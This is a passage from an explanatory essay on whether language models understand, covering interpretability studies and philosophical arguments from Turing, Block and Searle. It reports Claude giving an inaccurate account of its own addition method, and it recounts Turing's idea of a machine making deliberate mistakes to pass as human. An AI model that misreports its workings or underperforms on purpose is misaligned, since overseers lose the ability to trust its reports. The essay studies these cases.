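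A probe's results also depend on what researchers train it to detect. Linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones, but were over 99% accurate when later researchers had them tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, as Singh, Wen and colleagues recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The result doesn't seem to be limited to one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game learned very similar board features.

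### How the Othello model works out the board

An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time and flip the discs. The network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, concludes that the network probably combines many independent rules about small parts of the board. For example, when a player has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the model's estimate of who owns B4, C4 and D4 towards that player. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps because the corners are never legal in the first few moves.

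Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, this worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The probability the model gave the move fell nearly twice as much when the move depended on that pattern as when a different pattern made it legal. The model therefore partly uses these rules to compute its moves, but the layer's other neurons don't fit such short descriptions.

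A world model and a patchwork of rules are compatible. The Othello network uses a representation of the whole board, which it seems to build from rules that each cover a few squares.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Another small network learned a much tidier procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (today's language models are much larger transformers) to add hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others, as a network that had memorised its answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

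The researchers worked out the method from the weights and activations. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles using a standard identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

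For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 on this clock. With *k* = 1, each hour is about 3.19°, so 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. Their cosines are 0.750 and −0.935, and their sines are −0.662 and 0.354. The identity gives 0.750 × (−0.935) − (−0.662) × 0.354, or about −0.47. This is the cosine of 117.9°, the angle for 37.

One circle isn't enough in practice, because 37 would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and has no natural way to wrap round.

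Interventions confirmed the explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies did serious damage, while removing everything else reduced the network's error by 70%.

The training record also shows why answers alone can mislead. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, the network's scores stayed flat, with correct answers on the training sums and poor results on the rest. The researchers removed the five frequencies at different points in training and found that, during this period, the network was gradually coming to rely on the circle method even for sums it had memorised.

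This outcome isn't guaranteed. The delayed improvement occurred only when training included weight decay (a pressure to keep the weights small) or something similar. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also cites research in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same sums.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

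Large language models are harder to study, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", artificial units that often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced one another and tested their explanations by intervening in the original model.

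Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the whole sentence, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers found features for Texas inside the model, suppressed them, and activated features for California, and Claude then answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore used the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin.

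Claude adds 36 and 59 using two processes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit from a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced that conversation, they found the same two routes as before. They think Claude learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, and that training separately shaped how it adds. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and a false account doesn't show that it can't add.

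Claude also uses the lookup in texts that don't look like sums. In one citation, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. This requires adding 36 to 1959, and the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A memorised year wouldn't change in this way, so the model seems to have one small addition table that it uses in many settings.

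Experiments on rhyme indicate that a language model can prepare for a later word even though it produces one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the new line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the ending and some of the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports a similar result for the chess engine Leela, which isn't a language model but represents future best moves and relies on them in certain positions.

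Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. Their examples show that these mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not that they are typical of it.

### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It classifies individual neurons by the narrow rule each seems to follow, such as responding when the result has certain digits or falls within a certain range. Many of these neurons together can make the right answer the most probable one, even though no single neuron does the calculation.

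Claude's two routes could be described in the same way, since neither can do the sum alone. Together they would give the right answer to every sum, as long as the rough estimate was always within four of the correct answer. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low. The method is unusual, but it could work for sums that were not in the model's training data.

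Some researchers think a model may use more than one kind of process. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that heuristics explain how models compare measurements. It adds that its methods can't rule out exact calculation and that models may use both.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known evidence against world models comes from a study of orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems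 that weren't in the training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. A model that already relied on Newton's law should have learned this easily, but the predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

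Vafa and colleagues use what they call an inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a model on many small, invented tasks rather than reading its activations. The answers to these tasks depend only on the true state of the world, such as the current Othello board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that relies on the board should treat them alike. It should also usually give different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, their Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer that had never trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves.

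This result doesn't necessarily contradict the successful edits by Li and colleagues, because the experiments test different things. The edits show that an Othello model can use an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that such models don't readily use it for other tasks. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a poor result may partly reflect how the model learns from a small dataset.

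In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to the way its coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the model never fully learned which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. Linear probes then found the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly in the activations of a model that could use the last 100 positions, and found the force when a model could use only the last two.

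The model given the longer history also made better predictions, so training a network only to predict orbits did little to favor Newton's account over Kepler's. Whether such a network has a world model depends on whether an accurate ellipse counts as one. The evidence that a network learned Newton's account is also weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used probes without interventions. The force in their simulation is roughly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, so a linear probe might find it in any network that represents all three.

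### How the training text can decide the outcome

Liu and colleagues changed what their networks represented by limiting how many past positions the networks could use. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that the structure of the training text also matters, because it determines whether a language model reasons in steps. In their account, this depends on how much earlier text is needed to predict the next token. If a few recent tokens are enough, a model can learn each small step separately and combine the steps in new ways. If a long stretch of text is needed, the model has to rely on similarity between whole problems. They call this pattern recognition, a narrower use of the term than one that includes abstract patterns.

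They represent the steps as a de Bruijn graph. Each point in the graph is a possible sequence of the *c* most recent tokens, and each link adds one token and drops the oldest. A complete solution is a path through the graph. Imagine 21 towns in a row, with two roads between each town and the next. There are 2²⁰ routes from one end to the other, or more than a million, but only 40 roads. A driver who knows all the roads can follow any of the routes. Nadgir and colleagues prove that, to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths, a learner needs on average at most

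|*E*| / ε

random examples, where |*E*| is the number of links. For the towns, 40/0.05 gives at most 800 examples to cover 95% of the routes. In their experiments, small transformers learned over 95% of the paths in some graphs after training on as little as one path in a hundred billion.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve equations, using three kinds of training text.

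| What the model wrote before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4% |
| Each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" | 58.7% |
| Each operation and the equation it produced | 97.3% |

Writing out the operations barely helped unless the model also wrote the current equation. When it didn't write the equation, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect working, so the working was only loosely connected to the answer. In a separate task about what the characters in a story believe, models that kept a record of the current situation got 86.6% right, while models that retold the events at similar length got 43.8%, so extra length doesn't explain the benefit.

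Reasoning in steps also had a drawback. When the researchers inserted random operations into the working, models that wrote the equation after every step became less accurate than models that never wrote it. The models that wrote it continued from the latest equation even if it was wrong. Nadgir and colleagues therefore recommend recording the current state fairly often, but not after every step.

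They also tested larger models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-14B usually writes about a thousand tokens of working for a GSM8K problem. When it could use only the question and its last 70 tokens, it kept three-quarters of its accuracy. With 70 random tokens from its earlier working instead, it got nothing right. This intervention shows that the model can solve many school problems by moving from one recent result to the next. It doesn't show how the model produces each step, which could involve recall or a template.

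### From small networks to large ones

The small networks show that training a network to predict the next item can produce more than a list of surface correlations. They don't show what a much larger model has learned about law or medicine. The Othello network has 25 million weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion, and each small network had only one task. Researchers also knew what to look for, since Othello has a board and clock arithmetic has a right answer. Nanda and colleagues note that even their one-layer network took a lot of manual work to analyse, and that larger models use more and larger circuits.

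A language model has to use the same weights for a huge variety of texts. This might lead it to develop reusable parts, like Claude's addition table, or leave it with several half-finished methods that compete with one another. The detailed evidence about Claude comes from a model released two years before the proofs of late 2026, and it concerns what the model does within single rounds of calculation, whereas those proofs involved long workings and tools.

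Research from 2026 has started to fill this gap, with mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B appears to solve word problems with an orderly procedure, but some attention heads in Gemma 4 12B are sensitive to content. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes that much of the work on large models infers an algorithm only from inputs and outputs. But it cites studies that combined probes with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, and found identifiable methods that models use to track a changing situation.

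In one study, researchers had language models follow a series of shuffles and identified two methods the models used. One, an associative scan, combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles take three rounds instead of eight, which suits a network with a limited number of layers.

### Algorithm or heuristics

An efficient parallel algorithm can look like a jumble of separate rules. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Othello points to a standard circuit for adding numbers quickly, in which each part performs a simple logical operation and no single part looks like addition. Similarly, a program that checks every square of a board in turn would become many separate local checks if it ran in parallel. The commenter suggests treating the rules as an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them.

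How orderly a network looks also depends on the tools researchers use. Researchers had used mathematics suited to addition to analyse networks that had learned multiplication on a clock. This made the networks seem to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a much less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the choice of mathematics produced this result, and that the networks were turning each number into a power of the same base and adding the exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 directly gives 12, which is also 5 on that clock.

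The circle method is clearly an algorithm if the test is whether it has a short description. Claude's way of adding comes close, since "estimate the sum and look up the last digit" covers a great many cases. The five laws of gravity are the least like an algorithm, because nothing simpler seems to connect them. The Othello rules are harder to classify. Many of them may be copies of one rule about trapped discs, applied to different squares, but the network still suggests an illegal move about once in 10,000 turns, which a short program that applied the rules of the game would never do.

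## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough for real intelligence

The difference between an orderly procedure and a patchwork of rules matters here only if intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Some people think it doesn't: a system that behaves intelligently in every situation is intelligent, and calling its intelligence "real" adds nothing. Others think a system could behave perfectly without being intelligent.

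Much of the dispute over "real" intelligence is about whether intelligence is more like a banknote or a proof. Even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on who printed it. But a proof is real if every step is valid, no matter who or what wrote it.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their behaviour. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from another room. The man tries to pass as the woman, and an interrogator has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later versions, known as Turing tests, ask a judge to tell a machine from a person.

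Because the players type their answers, the interrogator can't judge them by looks or voice but can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The sample answer to the sum comes after half a minute and is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He accepted that a machine might think in a way unlike humans and lose the game, so losing would be little evidence that it couldn't think. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

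Turing's main argument was that people already judge one another by behaviour. Nobody can observe another person's thinking, so we follow what he called a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Examiners also use a version of his imitation game when they question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". For example, someone who has written a sonnet comparing a person to a summer's day should be able to explain why "a winter's day" would be worse, although it fits the metre equally well.

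A language model can pass an oral exam with an explanation that doesn't describe what it actually did. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a textbook account of its addition that would have satisfied an examiner, but it had used another method. People can also give false accounts of what they do. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that some patients with a divided brain invent explanations for their own odd behaviour.

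Rapaport sees the Turing test as a description of how people come to regard something as intelligent, so the result depends on the judge. "Credulous" judges have a friendly conversation and notice nothing wrong, while "incredulous" ones know what to look for and probe for weaknesses. He therefore thinks there is no single answer to whether language models have passed. Anyone who accepts an AI summary at the top of a search page is acting as a judge, perhaps without realising it. When Rapaport looked up the actor David Alan Grier, Google's summary credited him with a second career as a professor of technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he found that the professor was a different man with the same name.

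Rapaport lists 18 things that an incredulous judge might look for and thinks current models lack many of them, though he warns that the list may already be out of date, and some of it is. For example, he writes that models can't yet tell whether a plan is working, but an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries something else does at least a simple version of this. Other items are harder to judge. A model can ask a good question, but Rapaport doubts that it comes from "real curiosity", and no list of behaviours can settle that doubt if behaving curiously isn't enough to be curious.

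### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even flawless conversation wouldn't be enough. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. Their machine works by searching this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. It then searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The argument runs as follows:

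1. This machine could reply sensibly to anything an interrogator typed.
2. The machine would not be intelligent.
3. Therefore, the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies comes from the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The brilliant moves in these games are not evidence of the man's own intelligence.

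One objection to the first premise is that the machine couldn't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Anyone who argues this has to find a fault in how the machine converses, which is hard if everything it prints is sensible.

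Block's machine would be impractically large. He cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 of these sensible sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be conceivable, because one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly.

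The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested fixing the definition by requiring a system to reply sensibly without searching through a rapidly growing number of possibilities. This concedes Block's point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Block requires only some "richness" in the processing, which he admits he can't define exactly. He doesn't require the processing to be human. If Martians wrote good journal articles and made enjoyable films, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

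### From the table to a language model

A language model can't be a table of this kind. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. Even if each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights could store a whole string, the model could hold fewer than one in 10⁸² of them.

Most of those strings are gibberish, which a model doesn't need to store, so it is fairer to count only sensible sentences. Block guessed that there are 10¹⁵ of these, which is about 5,700 for each of GPT-3's weights. That would give 10³⁰ possible pairs of sentences, or nearly six billion billion for each weight. Models reply sensibly in conversations far longer than two sentences, so they must generalise, which means responding suitably to text they haven't stored.

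But very simple programs also generalise. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitates a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, can respond to any input. It looks for keywords, ranks some above others, such as "father" above "everybody", and swaps "you" with "me". If someone types "You don't agree with me", it can reply with a question about why they think it doesn't agree with them, although nobody stored that question in advance. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

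Block also imagined a hybrid with a modest stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and misread questions. This hybrid is much closer than the giant table to what sceptics think a language model is. Only evidence about a model's internal workings, not the arithmetic, can rule out that it is such a hybrid. So far researchers have found recall and narrow rules in some cases and general procedures in others. Someone can therefore accept Block's conclusion without being a sceptic about language models.

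The source of a good answer may also matter. If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a famous riddle word for word, the credit also belongs to someone else. But when Claude and Alpöge found their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they had no earlier proof to copy. Block still doesn't treat originality as decisive. He says his table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because looking up a line is such an elementary process.

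### The Chinese room

Block's objection applies to one very simple kind of program, while Searle's, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), applies to all programs. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together replies. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his terms, the program has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, an encyclopedia entry, he meant this to apply to all digital computers, now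 or in the future.

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This doesn't quite follow. The man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nothing in him understands it, because parts often have properties that the whole lacks. A person's heart weighs about 300 grams, for example, but the person doesn't. Searle anticipates the idea of a separate Chinese-speaking system inside the man, and says that it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That description assumes that the system doesn't understand Chinese, which is what he is trying to prove. But he fairly objects that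 his critics' only reason for thinking the system understands is that it gives the right answers. The two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough, and the thought experiment does little to settle that.

The picture of a man with a rulebook also makes the computation look small. To produce one token from GPT-3 by hand, he would need to do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which would take about 11,000 years at one step a second. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but an intuition about someone shuffling cards in a room may be a poor guide to a process this large.

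Searle's argument gives no reason to expect language models to fail at any task. He assumes that the replies from his Chinese room are perfect, so a sceptic who points out that models fail on altered riddles is making a different argument. Finding a representation of a game board or an addition procedure inside a model wouldn't change Searle's mind either, because he would regard it as more syntax. If understanding a task means having a method that works across its cases, the room understands Chinese conversation very well, but Searle uses the word to mean knowing what the symbols are about. He thinks machines can have this kind of understanding, since brains are machines, but that they need the causal powers of a brain. He doesn't think a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's neurons would be enough, and he leaves it to science to find out what would be.

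### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns from text alone can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. Such a system receives the expressions but never the intentions or the things those intentions are about.

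In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is what B used to say about similar messages, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently needs advice on making a weapon. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear and can't help.

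Bender and Koller predict that any system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. GPT-2, a model from 2019, seemed to support their prediction. When they described the bear and the sticks to it, its reply was "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give much better answers about physical objects, though some still fail on questions like the car wash.

Bender and Koller could reply that these models have learned from more than text. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, which excludes today's chatbots. For example, they take the meaning of a computer program to be the way it turns inputs into outputs, and imagine training a model on a huge amount of code without showing it what any program does. Developers now train models by running the code the models write and rewarding what works. For programs, at least, this supplies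 the information that the imagined model lacked. Images can do something similar for coconuts, since a model trained on captioned photographs can pick one out, which the octopus couldn't. Searle wouldn't accept this. He imagines that some of the Chinese symbols come from a robot's camera, and argues that the man in the room would just have more symbols to match.

A model may also learn more from text alone than the octopus story suggests. The octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model learns from millions of people describing the same world. Even the small Othello network built a representation of the board from only the names of squares. It couldn't have pointed to a real disc, so Bender and Koller could still deny that it had learned what the names mean. But it had recovered the structure of the board they describe, and some people would count that as part of meaning.

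In 2021, Bender and colleagues gave this scepticism its most famous label, "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random). *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes their description of a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Rapaport quotes their claim that the resulting text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind.

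The word "haphazardly" is hard to reconcile with the Othello network's internal representation of the board, or with a model that chooses a rhyme before it starts the line. The claim that models lack communicative intent has held up better. Bender and her colleagues based it partly on the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Rapaport notes that developers could change this by having a model share thoughts with a listener during training.

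### "It's just statistics"

Some people argue that a language model can't reason because it is just statistics, or just multiplying numbers. That is an accurate low-level description, but the conclusion follows only if no system that works this way can reason, which their opponents deny.

Without such a premise, the same form of argument would show that people don't think. Rapaport remarks that if someone asked what he was doing, he could truthfully answer "firing neurons". He would also be writing an essay by firing those neurons. A critic could reply that neurons are special in a way arithmetic isn't, which is close to Searle's view. The argument would then depend on a theory about biology rather than on the model being statistical.

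A low-level description can sometimes show that a system isn't intelligent. Block's machine finds the stored conversation and prints the next line. This is a good reason to think it isn't intelligent, because that is its whole method and the method is trivial. "Statistics" is a much vaguer description. It covers both counting which word most often follows "twinkle" and the calculations Claude used to work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anyone who objects that a model only does statistics needs to say which calculation it performs and why that falls short of reasoning.

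It is right to call a language model a next-token predictor, and not just a number cruncher, because training rewarded it for predicting tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* argues that the same kind of reasoning should justify an at least slightly higher-level description. Training now also rewards models for correct answers and working programs, so one could call them problem solvers on similar grounds. But what a model was rewarded for is weak evidence of how it works. For example, training rewarded the skin-lesion network for correct diagnoses, and it learned to look for rulers.

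### Whether a model "believes" anything

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, urges caution in applying everyday words for the mind to language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he compares a man called Bob with a simple chatbot called BOT. Both answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows who is asking and why, and he can check a map or argue if someone doubts him. The model inside BOT gives probabilities for the next word. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though the rhyme doesn't state a fact about the world.

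He doesn't object to loose talk that nobody takes seriously, such as saying that a phone thinks its owner is in the car park, because it does no harm. But people may well believe similar talk about a language model.

Some readers took Shanahan to be making the "just statistics" argument. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies this and says he is asking when a word is appropriate. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he looks at how people use words as part of a shared life. People use "believe" for someone who can check whether a pot is full of water and change what they do after looking. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do that. Shanahan thinks the word fits better as developers add images, then tools such as web search and running code, and then a robot body.

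This is a reply to people who defend the models by arguing that the meaning of a word lies in its use. Even if they are right, a chatbot that always puts "full" in the right place in a sentence has learned only part of the word's use, because it hasn't learned the part that involves checking whether a pot is full. An agent does somewhat better, since it may report that it has fixed a bug, run the tests, see them fail and withdraw the claim. On Shanahan's account, then, whether "believes" is the right word depends on the whole system, so the word could fit one product but not another built on the same model.

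In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and becoming more so. They think these terms are often useful but also bring in assumptions, for example that models must reason in ordinary language or that tests designed for people suit models. Such assumptions can mislead enthusiasts, who may treat a model's exam result as if a law student had earned it, and sceptics, who may treat a silly mistake as if a person had made it.

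Whether a model feels anything is a separate question, and none of these arguments settles it. Turing discussed Professor Jefferson's objection that a machine can't equal a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. He replied that his own question could be answered without first explaining consciousness. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and Rapaport leaves conscious experience out of his list. A system might reason well and feel nothing, while an animal that can't reason much can presumably still feel pain. Asking the model is little help, because people have written a great deal about their feelings, and a model trained on that writing could produce similar sentences whether or not it had feelings. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* holds that current models are more than stochastic parrots, but finds little reason to take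 their claims to be conscious at face value.

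## What makes intelligence general, and how it is tested

A program can play superb chess without being generally intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

Researchers disagree about what a system needs beyond a skill like chess for its intelligence to count as general. The answer now has financial consequences, because Microsoft has special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since October 2025, a panel of experts has had to verify any such announcement, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

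### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be anything that acts, not just a language model with tools. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice after some rounds and change its guess.

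They combine an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. *E* contains every environment that follows computable rules and never gives a total reward above 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

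Suppose a simple game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 20 (both figures are invented). A perfect chess player that can do nothing else scores 2^(−20), about one in a million. An agent that collects half the reward in the simple game and none at chess scores 0.5 × 2^(−3), or 0.0625, which is 65,536 times as much.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Intelligence tests accept only 10, because the rule behind it is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but doesn't accept Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. Under these weights,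 skill at running a hospital would hardly affect the score, because the task takes far more than 20 bits to describe.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. The lengths of these descriptions also depend on the programming language. A change of ten bits would alter an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, though Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to make only a small difference. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward. The score also doesn't depend on what happens inside an agent, so Block's giant table of conversations would get full credit for every conversation it handled.

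### Learning new skills efficiently

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can give a system by using enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses the same idea to define AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

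Efficiency can be measured in several ways, such as by examples, time, money or moves in a game, and the choice can change whether a person or a model ranks as more efficient. A model may learn a game in fewer moves than a person but use far more electricity.

### Human-level ability across many tasks

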